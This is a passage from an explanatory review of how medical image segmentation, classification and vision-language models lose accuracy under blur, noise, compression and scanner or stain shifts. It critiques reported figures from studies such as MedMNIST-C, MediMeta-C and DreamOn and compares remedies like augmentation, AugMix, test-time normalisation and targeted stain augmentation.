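| SAM-Med2D | All parameters | 0.896 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
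| SAM-Med2D | LoRA | 0.767 | 0.053 | 0.057 |

Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. Even with that model, LoRA lowered the score on clean images by 0.13 but added only 0.03 to 0.04 to the loss from corruption. These LoRA models had learned the task less well to begin with, and a higher rank or longer training might have changed both results.

*MoPET* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for models that classify images. The researchers trained the models on clean images and applied one random corruption from MedMNIST-C to each test image. LoRA was among the most robust methods, while retraining all the parameters ranked in the middle. The worst method, AdaptFormer, which inserts small trainable modules into the network, had a median loss of 19.3 percentage points. The two studies used different tasks, models and corruptions, so a developer can't assume that LoRA makes a model more or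 less robust.

### Questions, boxes and captions

Cui and colleagues also tested five vision-language models, using 500 samples for each task. On multiple-choice questions about medical images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest clean accuracy, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, while MedGemma, a medical model, lost 3.1. (Newer models have since replaced both general-purpose ones.)

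Gemini's loss of 36.1 points is hard to reconcile with another result. The most damaging corruptions for these questions, two kinds of blur, reportedly lowered scores by about 8 points. If that is an average over all five models, it is too low. Gemini, GPT-4o mini and MedGemma lost a total of 45 points, so the average over five models is 9 points even if the other two lost nothing, and the worst corruptions must lower scores by more than the average corruption does. So either the blur figure leaves Gemini out, or the 36.1 points apply only to some of the settings.

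Losses were also large when the models had to draw a box around a structure named in the text. After LoRA training, MedGemma scored 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on corrupted ones, while its successor, MedGemma 1.5, fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. JPEG-like compression and Gaussian noise each lowered scores by about 33 points.

The scoring rule exaggerates such losses. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. For a box of the right size that has slipped sideways by a fraction d of its width, the IoU is

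$$\frac{1-d}{1+d}$$

This equals 0.5 when d is one third. A box that is off by 30% of its width on the clean image and 37% on the corrupted one therefore changes from being scored correct to being scored wrong, although a radiologist might hardly notice the difference.

Captions, in contrast, seemed almost unaffected. Their BLEU score, which is based on the word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption, fell by less than 0.02. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on broad image features that survive corruption. But BLEU is also insensitive to clinical errors, since changing "a nodule in the left lung" to "no nodule in the left lung" reverses the diagnosis but leaves most of the words in place.

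Cui and colleagues conclude that retraining models for a task improves their performance but makes them less robust, since the retrained box-drawing models lost the most. Their experiment can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the task, because only the box-drawing task involved retraining. Without it, the general-purpose models scored only 0% to 10% on box-drawing even with clean images, too low for a useful comparison of robustness.

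### Models with little to lose

This problem affects much of the evidence from MediMeta-C, on which Imam and colleagues tested five vision-language models that classify an image by matching it with text labels. They made one of these, RobustMedCLIP, by retraining BioMedCLIP with LoRA on 10% of the clean training images. The other four had no such retraining, although UniMedCLIP had already learned from MedMNIST, whose blood-cell and OCT images have the same classes as those in MediMeta-C. The table gives each model's percent accuracy on clean images and its average across all seven corruptions.

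| Images (classes) | CLIP | MedCLIP | BioMedCLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 17.8 → 18.4 | 13.8 → 12.8 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 11.6 → 14.7 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Mammograms (2) | 41.1 → 42.2 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 39.6 → 39.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 37.5 → 37.0 | 41.0 → 38.7 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 37.5 → 38.6 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Retinal photographs (2) | 78.3 → 78.8 | 54.1 → 51.9 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 78.9 → 78.7 | 79.4 → 71.6 |
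| OCT (4) | 24.3 → 24.9 | 36.7 → 29.3 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 24.7 → 25.0 | 67.7 → 48.2 |

Apart from RobustMedCLIP's, most of the models' scores barely changed because the models were close to guessing. On mammograms, UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on the clean images and under every corruption, which suggests that it gave the same answer for every image. Giving the opposite answer every time would score 60.43%. RobustMedCLIP scored 60.74% on the clean images, which is only one more correct answer out of 326.

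Some models may seem to resist corruption on retinal photographs because they gave the same answer regardless of the image, which is a simpler explanation than Imam and colleagues' suggestion that the anatomy provides context. BioMedCLIP scored 20.94% on the clean photographs and UniMedCLIP scored 79.06% under impulse noise. These scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model called every eye normal and the other called every eye abnormal.

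A model that gives the same answer for every image can even get the best robustness score. On breast ultrasound images from MedMNIST, UniMedCLIP scored 73.08% in all eight conditions and had the best mean corruption error of the five models, 64.7. RobustMedCLIP was slightly more accurate on clean images but had a worse mean corruption error, 78.7, because its accuracy fell on corrupted images.

The informative results are therefore RobustMedCLIP's on blood cells, OCT and chest X-rays, where it lost 37, 20 and 10 points. Impulse noise hurt it most on blood cells, cutting accuracy from 80% to 19%, while it still scored 68% on brighter images. On OCT, pixelation was the worst corruption, with accuracy at 28%.

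More clean training data did not reliably improve accuracy on corrupted blood cell images. Going from 1% to 3% of the training images raised accuracy on clean images from 46% to 66%, but accuracy on corrupted images only from 31% to 32%. Going from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy from 73% to 80%, while corrupted accuracy fell from 45% to 43%.

A model can keep a larger share of its clean performance than another model and still rank lower on corrupted images. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on 50 images per class. Under common corruptions, ABMIL kept 96% of its clean performance, while their own ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL was weaker on most of the clean datasets, and ZACH-ViT ranked higher on both the clean and the corrupted ones.

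### Missed fractures and false alarms

A loss of accuracy can mean missed disease or false alarms, and the type of corruption can determine which. Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, tested a network on 640 wrist radiographs, of which 46% showed a fracture. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall that they report. (Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity.)

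| Test images | Accuracy | Missed fractures, of 295 | False alarms, of 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Gaussian blur, spread of 2 pixels | 76.3% | 27 | 125 |
| Grey Gaussian noise, 6 of 256 levels | 77.3% | 35 | 110 |
| JPEG compression, strength 50 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |
| JPEG compression, strength 90 | 76.6% | 26 | 124 |
| Local contrast enhancement, strongest | 77.0% | 136 | 11 |
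| Screenshot from the program ImageJ | 78.1% | 35 | 105 |

The network was almost equally accurate on blurred and contrast-enhanced images, but it made opposite errors. With blur, it flagged 100 more healthy wrists as fractured and missed one more fracture. With contrast enhancement, it missed 110 more fractures. The enhancement, called CLAHE, strengthens contrast separately in each small region, and people use it to make X-rays easier to read. A hospital that turned it on to help its radiologists could make this network miss nearly half of all fractures, at least at the strongest setting.

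Moderate JPEG compression mainly caused misses, while the strongest compression caused false alarms. Lin and colleagues write that the network was still more than 81% accurate at the strongest setting and 90% accurate at strength 70, but their results table lists 76.6% and 86.1%. The table therefore doesn't support their suggestion that hospitals could compress images this much with little harm.

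The network coped better with coloured noise than with grey noise of the same strength, at 82.2% against 77.3%. Lin and colleagues think the reason may be that the training images were all grey. Averaging offers another explanation. Coloured noise has separate random errors in the red, green and blue channels, so a network that averages the three reduces a noise of 6 levels to

$$6/\sqrt{3} \approx 3.5$$

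Grey noise of 3 and 4 levels gave accuracies of 86.9% and 84.2%, so averaging could account for the whole difference.

### Slides that all look normal

Blur had the opposite effect on PathCLIP, a vision-language model for microscope slides. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested it on 6,574 lung tissue patches with tumour and 1,832 normal ones. Its accuracy was 92.1% on the original patches, 52.4% at the mildest blur and 21.8% at the strongest. Normal patches make up 21.8% of the set, so at the strongest blur the model must have classified practically every patch as normal and missed nearly all the tumours.

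In a second task, the model had to find the five patches in the collection most similar to a given patch, and it succeeded only if all five had the right class. It did so for 94.8% of the original patches and 74.4% of those with the strongest blur, while picking patches at random would succeed about 23% of the time. So the model's image features still differed between tumour and normal tissue after blurring, but they had shifted and no longer matched the word for tumour.

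On bone cancer slides, which have three classes, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 59.5% at the strongest blur, and even that may overstate the effect of blur. Shrinking the images by 20%, 40% or 60% lowered accuracy by about 6 points each time, to between 63.2% and 63.5%. It should have made almost no difference, because the shrunken images still had more pixels than the model can take. Mild changes in contrast and saturation lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Zheng and colleagues may have saved or resized the corrupted images differently from the originals, in which case some of the loss comes from that step.

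### Comparing architectures and corruptions

MedMNIST-C, the older baseline from 2024, gives the clearest comparison of network designs because Di Salvo and colleagues trained them all on the same 12 datasets. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which processes an image with small sliding filters. Its balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares them all with one another. Its balanced accuracy fell less, from 78.9% to 72.0%.

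The transformer made fewer errors than the reference network, AlexNet, in every category of corruption, and half as many under noise. ResNet-50 had its worst score relative to AlexNet, 177, on the "digital" corruptions (JPEG compression and pixelation). These may not be the corruptions that harmed ResNet-50 most, because the score also depends on how well AlexNet did on them.

Other studies disagree about which corruption is worst:

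| Model and task | Most damaging corruption |
|---|---|
| Scaphoid network, detecting fractures | Blur, among corruptions that changed pixel values about equally |
| PathCLIP, classifying lung tissue | Blur and low resolution |
| RobustMedCLIP, classifying blood cells | Impulse noise |
| MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, outlining structures | OCT motion artefacts and light reflections |
| MedGemma models, drawing boxes | Compression and Gaussian noise |
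| Models that match radiographs with reports | Gaussian noise |

The last row comes from *MedProbCLIP*, which reports substantial losses even at mild noise levels. It describes some models' relatively better scores at certain blur levels as spurious.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how strongly the images were corrupted. The strongest noise in the scaphoid study had a standard deviation of 6 grey levels, or 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of 0.08 on the same scale, more than three times as strong.

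Structural similarity gives a rough common scale for comparing blur in the two studies. The strongest blur in the scaphoid study left an average similarity of 0.87, which would be only level 2 of 5 in MedFM-Robust. The fracture network's accuracy still fell by 20 points, while the outlining models in MedFM-Robust lost little IoU on average, even with level 5 included. Accuracy and IoU are different measures, but the contrast is plausible because blur can hide a hairline fracture while leaving the edge of a large organ easy to follow.

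### Fine detail that radiologists ignore

One explanation for these failures is that networks rely on fine texture that people don't use. The best evidence is a reader study by Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*. They passed mammograms through a low-pass filter, which weakens the high spatial frequencies that make up sharp edges and texture. They used nine levels of filtering, from none to severe, and expressed each as a wavelength in millimetres on the breast so that the levels don't depend on image size.

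Ten radiologists with varying experience each read the same 720 examinations. Each radiologist saw an examination once, at a random setting, so nobody could recognise a blurred case from an earlier, sharper view. Five networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, assessed every examination at all nine settings. A statistical model then separated the effect of the filter from other influences. It put the probability of a positive reading at

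$$P = \sigma\left(b_g + \mu_n + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The first two terms account for the lesion type and the individual case, and the last accounts for the tendencies of each reader or network. γ is the effect of filter setting s on lesion type g.

The effect of filtering depended on the type of lesion. For microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, filtering made both radiologists and networks less confident and less able to separate cancers from other cases. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, it had no measurable effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse in both respects. Analyzing the two types together would have hidden this difference.

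Makino and colleagues also asked radiologists to mark up to three suspicious regions in an image, then filtered the image only inside or only outside those regions. For soft tissue lesions, a significant share of the fine detail that the networks used lay outside. The experiment can't show whether this detail is a real sign of cancer that radiologists overlook or a trace of something unrelated to the disease.

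Networks trained on filtered images separated soft tissue cancers equally well at every filter setting. So the networks trained on unfiltered images didn't need the fine detail, and had relied on it because it was available during training.

The radiologists' results are less precise than the networks'. Each radiologist read about 80 examinations at each setting, and only some contained a soft tissue cancer, so the study could have missed a small loss.

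### Stored statistics that no longer fit

A second possible cause is batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps the outputs of each filter in a standard range. If a is the output of a filter, the network replaces it with

$$z = \alpha\,\frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The mean μ and variance v come from the training images and stay fixed afterwards. The network learns α and β, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

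Suppose an edge filter has outputs with mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and the next layer reacts only to values above 2. If the outputs are normally distributed, 2.3% of positions exceed 2. Noise that adds 3 to the variance doubles the standard deviation, but the network still divides by the clean-image value. Now 15.9% of positions exceed 2, and the image seems full of edges. If blur instead halves the clean-image standard deviation, only about 0.003% of positions exceed 2.

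The MedMNIST-C results partly fit this explanation. ResNet-50 and DenseNet121, which use batch normalisation, lost 19 and 20 points. AlexNet and the standard VGG16, which don't use it, lost 16 and 15. ViT-B/16, a transformer that calculates its means and variances afresh for each image, lost 7.

But these networks differ in many other ways. On ImageNet-C photographs, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet despite using batch normalisation, and Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because medical training sets are smaller. The simple account also doesn't fit the scaphoid result. That network raised more false alarms on blurred images, but it should have missed more fractures if blur merely switched off the filters that detect fracture lines.

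Batch normalisation is a plausible but unproven cause of the accuracy losses on MedMNIST-C. A direct test would be to recalculate μ and v from corrupted images, keep every learned parameter fixed, and measure how much accuracy recovers. Di Salvo and colleagues did not run this test.

### Radiologists and noisy ultrasound

*DreamOn* (Lerch, Huber and colleagues, 2024) compared radiologists with networks on noise instead of blur. Four radiologists, with a median of 18 years' experience, sorted 210 breast ultrasound images into normal, benign and malignant. Each of the seven noise levels had 30 images, and the levels ranged from no added noise to a level at which most of the networks were guessing. The noise doubled in strength with each level.

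The networks were all ResNet-18s, trained from scratch on 600 real images and, in most cases, 600 altered or generated ones. On images without added noise, every version had a higher median balanced accuracy than the radiologists. At levels 4 to 6, the order reversed:

| Noise level | Radiologists | Best network | Network without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.7% | 55.1% | 44.2% |
| 5 | 61.7% | 46.9% | 41.3% |
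| 6 | 58.4% | 45.3% | 34.7% |

Guessing would score 33.3%. At high noise, every radiologist did better than every network. But the radiologists' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), fell from between 0.54 and 0.68 up to level 4 to 0.38 at level 6. The networks mostly became overconfident as the noise increased.

The network that performed best at levels 4 and 6 was trained with DreamOn, the augmentation method that gives the paper its name. DreamOn uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. After training it on the three classes, Lerch and colleagues generated images that mixed classes, such as 20% benign and 80% malignant, and used those percentages as the labels. These images lie near the boundary between two classes, where classification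 is hardest.

As a control, they generated images of one class at a time. Accuracy at level 6 was 37.3% with these images and 45.3% with mixtures, which suggests that mixing helped. But at level 4, DreamOn beat a much simpler method, which blends two real images pixel by pixel, by only 0.7 points (55.1% against 54.4%), a negligible difference on a test set of 90 images. DreamOn was also less accurate than the simpler methods at low noise.

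Strangely, the radiologists improved as noise rose from level 1 to level 3. The small number of images may explain this. If the 30 images at a level had the same mix of classes as the whole collection, only about five were normal, and misclassifying one of those would lower a radiologist's balanced accuracy by nearly 7 points.

### Experience and context

The radiologists in both studies had probably seen many poor images during their careers, while the networks had trained on images without the added blur or noise. In the mammogram study, networks trained on filtered images no longer lost separation for soft tissue lesions, so lack of practice explains at least part of their gap with the radiologists. Lerch and colleagues didn't train a network on noisy images, so their study can't show how much of the radiologists' lead would remain after such training.

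The choice of noise levels also favoured the radiologists. Lerch and colleagues set the top level so that most networks would perform at chance, but made no such adjustment for people. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a few hundred images is also weak by current standards, and a larger network pretrained on other images might lose less performance.

The networks had trained on images from the same collection as the test images, with the same labelling habits and the same proportion of cancers. This could explain some of their lead over the radiologists on clean images, which Lerch and colleagues attribute to subtle patterns that people may not notice.

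The radiologists probably did not benefit from extra context. In the mammogram study, readers and networks both received all the standard views of each breast. In the ultrasound study, the radiologists judged still images and chose one of three answers. In a clinic, they could move the probe, ask about symptoms, or repeat a scan that was too noisy to read.

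## Does training on corrupted images make a model more robust?

The networks in the mammogram and ultrasound comparisons had mostly trained on images without added blur or noise. An obvious remedy is to add blurred and noisy images to the training set, a form of data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruption. But the improvement is largest for corruptions that resemble those used in training, and a hospital's images may have other faults.

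### How augmentation works

MedMNIST-C includes software for augmentation as well as test images. Each time a training image comes up, the program of Di Salvo and colleagues does the following:

1. It picks one corruption at random from the dataset's list, which also includes "no corruption".
2. It picks a random strength between the settings for severity 1 and severity 5.
3. It applies the corruption and passes the new image to the network with the original label.

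The list for chest X-rays has 13 corruptions, so on average one image in 14 stays clean. Training then looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over images and corruptions:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{c}\; L\big(f_\theta(c(x)),\, y\big)$$

As in testing, the label must still be correct after the image is corrupted. If blur erases a nodule and the image keeps the label "nodule", the network learns to report nodules that aren't visible.

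A developer also has to decide how many training images to corrupt. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, varied this share from 20% to 100%, using 10 small networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Corrupting 20% of the images caused no noticeable loss on clean test images, where the error rate was about 15%. The error rose by 3 points or more only in networks trained with 80% to 100% corrupted images. On corrupted test images, a share of 20% worked about as well as the higher shares. (Other kinds of augmentation can cost more, as DreamOn did at low noise.)

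Chuah and colleagues also tested combinations of noise, contrast, blur, rotation and tilt. Each training image had at most one of these corruptions, while each test image had a 50% chance of getting each one, so about 81% of the test images had two or more. Training on single corruptions still lowered the error rate by 9.9 points on chest X-rays and by 5.2 points on breast ultrasound. So some robustness carried over to new combinations, but the individual corruptions were the same in training and testing.

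### Seen and held-out corruptions in MedMNIST-C

Di Salvo and colleagues compared training on the tested corruptions with training on different ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the 12 datasets and measured its AUC on the corrupted test images. In one version, they trained on all the corruptions in the test. In the other, they left one category, such as noise or blur, out of training, tested the network on it, and repeated this for every category.

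They also tried three generic methods. CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another, and MixUp blends two images and their labels. RandAugment applies random changes, such as to colour or sharpness, regardless of the type of medical image. The table gives the AUC without augmentation, multiplied by 100, and the gain from each method.

| Training | Mean of all datasets | Skin lesions | Kidney tissue |
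|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation (AUC) | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| CutMix | +1.0 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| MixUp | +2.7 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| RandAugment | +3.9 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| Medical corruptions, tested category held out | +4.0 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| All the tested corruptions | +9.2 | +16.3 | +9.3 |

(The means for CutMix and MixUp leave out the chest X-ray set with 14 labels, which these methods don't support.)

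More than half of the 9.2-point gain depended on training with the corruption category used in the test, and on kidney tissue nearly all of the gain did. The 9.2-point figure is relevant to a hospital that knows which faults its scanner produces and can imitate them well, but 4.0 points is a better guide for faults that nobody anticipated. A model trained on the suite's own corruptions also can't be compared fairly with one that wasn't, because its score partly measures how well it fits the test.

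When the tested category was held out of training, medical corruptions were hardly better than RandAugment on average. They did better on five datasets, worse on six and the same on one. The comparison isn't quite even, because RandAugment includes changes of colour, contrast and brightness, which overlap with the colour corruptions in the test, while the held-out version excluded that category. On the other hand, Di Salvo and colleagues limited RandAugment to one change at a time, although it can chain several. Their case for using medical knowledge in augmentation therefore rests mainly on the 9.2-point result.

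Small datasets benefited most. When the tested corruption category was left out of training, the mean gain was 6.6 points on the four datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images and 2.7 points on the other eight. All these gains are in AUC, so they don't show whether sensitivity held up at a fixed threshold. The corruptions were also simulated, so the gains are little evidence of robustness to a new scanner or hospital.

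### Why similarity matters

A test may not be fair even if the exact test corruption is left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on sets of small photographs that contained no motion blur, then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes still did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did not. The geometric training images included overlaid, slightly shifted copies of the same picture, which look a lot like blur.

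To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues applied each transformation to 100 images and recorded the average change f in a network's internal features. They then drew a large sample A of training augmentations and found the one closest to the average for the test corruption c:

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\; \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c\, f(c) \big\|$$

They calculated this distance for 512 combinations of augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, its rank correlation with the error was above 0.6, so models trained on images more similar to the corrupted ones usually made fewer errors. Brightness was an exception.

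The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a few training examples similar to a corruption can be enough to make a model robust to it. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Similarly, Chuah and colleagues found that a 20% share was about as good as a larger one.

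Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from 10 corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C but to be about equally hard for an ordinary network. Every augmentation method they tried had a higher error on the new test than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of an image, cut the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new test.

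These experiments used photographs, but they suggest that even the 4.0-point gain on MedMNIST-C may overstate how much this training helps with a truly new fault. Because the suite's categories overlap, holding one out still leaves similar corruptions in the training data.

### AugMix

One way to cover more unknown corruptions is to train on a wider variety of images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, did this by mixing several altered copies of an image. Their program makes three copies and applies one to three random operations, such as rotation, to each. It then averages the copies with random weights w and blends the result with the original:

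$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, g_i(x)$$

Here gᵢ is the chain of operations for copy i, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending in the original keeps the image from becoming too unrealistic. Hendrycks and colleagues left out all noise and blur operations, and any others that overlapped with ImageNet-C.

AugMix also penalises the network for giving different predictions for the same picture. The program makes two mixed images and compares the three predictions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 when they are identical:

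$$L(p_{orig},\, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{orig};\, p_{mix1};\, p_{mix2})$$

If a network predicts a 90% probability of pneumonia for the original image and 60% and 30% for the two mixed images, the divergence between the three predictions is about 0.14. If it predicts 90%, 88% and 86%, the divergence is about 0.001.

AugMix lowered one network's error on small corrupted photographs from 27.5% to 10.9%. It also held up better than Patch Gaussian in Mintun and colleagues' test, with an error of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new corruptions. Variety in the training distortions seems to be important. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier trained a ResNet-50 to give similar predictions for clean and noisy images, using only one kind of noise. The network's mean corruption error got worse at every setting they tried, and it didn't become more robust even to other kinds of noise.

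These results don't show whether AugMix suits medical images. Di Salvo and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it combines several chains of changes, while their own method applies one. AugMix also takes more computation, since the network has to process three versions of each image, and it could make small lesions harder to see. Suppose a nodule is 20 grey levels brighter than the lung, and AugMix mixes the original image with three shifted or rotated copies. If the original gets half the weight and the copies share the rest equally, the nodule is only 10 levels brighter in the mixed image, which also contains three false nodules of about 3 levels each. A large pool of fluid would lose much less contrast.

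### Learning from more clean images

Some methods try to improve robustness without any corrupted training images. For example, Imam and colleagues made RobustMedCLIP by retraining BioMedCLIP on clean images. They used LoRA to change only the parts of the image encoder that control how strongly patches of the image influence one another. This involved about 1% of the encoder's 87 million parameters, and the longest training run took 1.6 hours.

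On blood cells, this raised BioMedCLIP's accuracy by 71 points on clean images but by only 34 points on corrupted ones. The training mainly taught the model the task, and only part of what it learned survived corruption. (MedFM-Robust and *MoPET* disagree on whether LoRA itself helps.)

Imam and colleagues believe that the variety of image types matters more than the number of images. They tested different numbers of images but didn't test training on fewer types, so their results can't confirm this. The benefit also varied. On clean retinal photographs sorted into five classes, RobustMedCLIP scored 12.8%, while BioMedCLIP scored 18.0%. The ResNet version of RobustMedCLIP scored only 16.7% on clean blood cell images.

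Self-supervised pretraining uses images without labels. Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, cut images into tiles, shuffled them and trained a network to work out the arrangement. To solve this puzzle, the network has to learn where parts of the body lie relative to each other. They then trained the same network on a small labelled set to detect pneumonia in X-rays or outline organs in CT.

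The benefit was small on clean images, with pneumonia accuracy rising from 73.9% to 76.1% and Dice overlap for organs from 0.900 to 0.910. On corrupted images, the pretrained network did better under all seven corruptions for X-rays and all but impulse noise for CT. Impulse noise reduced both networks to a Dice overlap of about 0.1 on CT.

On a different CT dataset with no added corruption, pretraining raised the Dice overlap for kidneys from 0.486 to 0.670. This large gain under a natural shift is the most useful result, though a model with an overlap of 0.670 still gets much of the outline wrong.

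The drawback is that pretraining needs many more images. The CT network had eight labelled scans, and the pretraining added 913 from several other collections. Navarro and colleagues credit both the extra images and the puzzle. Nobody can say how much the puzzle contributed without a comparison in which another method learns from the same 913 scans.

### Adapting the model during use

A model can also adapt to new images after training. The simplest method applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescale their internal values using a mean and variance stored from the training images. The developer replaces the stored mean and variance with ones calculated from a batch of new images, without changing the learned parameters. This needs no labels and takes little computation.

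For example, suppose a filter's output averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If half the training patients have the disease, the overall mean is 1. The network flags patients whose output is above that mean, which includes 84% of diseased patients and 16% of healthy ones. Then a new scanner adds 3 to every output. If the network keeps the old mean as its threshold, it flags nearly everyone. If the mean is recalculated from a large new batch that is also half diseased, it becomes 4, and the network performs as well as it did before.

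But the same step can cause errors when nothing is wrong with the scanner. If every patient in the batch is healthy, the new mean is 0, and the network flags half of them. If every patient is diseased, the new mean is 2, and the network misses half. The method adjusts for a change in the patients as if it were a change in the scanner. This is one reason methods that adjust for a new scanner can fail when disease prevalence has also changed.

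Small batches add random error. With eight patients drawn from an evenly mixed population, the recalculated mean has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2/8} = 0.5$$

which is half the distance between the cut-off and the average of either group. With 200 patients it drops to 0.1. A patient's result can therefore depend on who else was scanned that day. Averaging the old and new statistics reduces this problem but also corrects less of the scanner's effect.

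The evidence Mintun and colleagues cite for this method comes from general image recognition. In their own experiment on small photographs, they used augmented images to change only the network's normalisation statistics. The network again made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled those images.

Other methods update the model's learned parameters during use. Entropy minimisation, for instance, changes them to make the model's predictions more confident. This is dangerous in medicine because a model can reach complete confidence by classifying every patient as healthy.

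### Cleaning the image first

A hospital could try to repair the image instead of changing the model. In the 2018 preprint on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this with non-local means, a method that reduces noise by averaging pixels with similar surroundings. A program estimated the noise in each image and set the amount of smoothing, so clean images should have stayed almost unchanged. But the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 rose from 76.7 to 82.1.

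Their explanation is that the program also slightly blurred images that had no noise. An average increase of 5.4 points over 15 corruptions totals 81 points. If denoising didn't worsen the scores for the three types of noise, the scores for the other 12 corruptions must have worsened by at least 6.75 points on average. Smoothing a medical image carries an additional risk, since it can remove microcalcifications along with the noise.

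Contrast enhancement worked better in the same study. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied CLAHE, which strengthens local contrast, and retrained the network on enhanced images for five epochs (passes through the training set). The mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 74.5. The scaphoid network, which missed nearly half of all fractures under strong CLAHE, had no such retraining. A hospital that adds a cleaning step should therefore test the step and the model together, including on images that didn't need cleaning.

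### Augmentation tested across hospitals

The best evidence on real acquisition shift comes from histopathology, where laboratories differ in staining and scanners. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from several hospitals. The task is to tell whether a small patch of a slide contains a tumour, with training patches from three hospitals and test patches from another.

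With so few training hospitals, stain colour can correlate with the labels by chance. If the hospital with the darkest stain also supplies most of the tumour patches, a network can learn to associate dark stain with tumour. Adding more patches from the same hospitals would only strengthen this error. Flipping the patches doesn't help because it leaves their colour unchanged.

Removing every difference between hospitals, however, would also remove useful information. At one of the three, nearly half the patients had later-stage cancer, which affects how the tumour looks. Those visible features are useful at every hospital, and an augmentation that distorts the shape of cells can destroy them. Gao and colleagues therefore used what they call a targeted augmentation, which randomly changes only the amounts of the two stains and leaves the tissue structure alone.

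Accuracy at the new hospital was 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the previous best method. This gain is much more convincing than one on simulated corruptions, because the test images were real. But it depends on knowing in advance that stain colour is the main problem, and it was measured on only one task.

A generator can also learn stain changes from real slides. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) describes one, HistAuGAN, also tested on slides from the hospitals in Camelyon17. Models trained with it did better than models trained with ordinary colour changes at every hospital outside the training set. Their results also varied less between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in the area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 0.14 for colour changes and 0.22 for geometric ones.

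More recent work has turned to foundation models, which learn from very large collections of slides and then serve many tasks. Even with this much training data, they can still be sensitive to the scanner. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) describes tests of five such models on a dataset from several scanners. For four of them, a plot of the features grouped the slides by scanner instead of by specimen. Adding a training step with a contrastive loss, which rewards a model for giving matching images similar features, reduced the variation between scanners for all five and improved their predictions of mutations in the cancer gene EGFR.

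Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained the encoders of 10 foundation models to make them less sensitive to differences between scanners and stains. Their robustness index is high when patches with similar features share a tissue or cancer type, and low when they share only a hospital. The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved.

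The change was clearest in Phikon-v2. In one test, its features for image patches from five hospitals were grouped automatically. Before retraining, the groups partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether a patch contained a tumour. After retraining, they largely matched tumour and normal tissue and hardly reflected the hospitals. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining, so the improvement carried over to new sources.

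Performance on medical tasks improved less. Across 63 tasks on whole slides, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6. Gene-expression predictions improved slightly for nine of the 10 models, and one model got a little worse on a set of patch-level tasks. Filiot and colleagues work partly for Waiv, the company that released two of the retrained models, so an independent test would be valuable. It should measure sensitivity and specificity at a new hospital, because the robustness index doesn't measure how many tumours a finished diagnostic model would find there.

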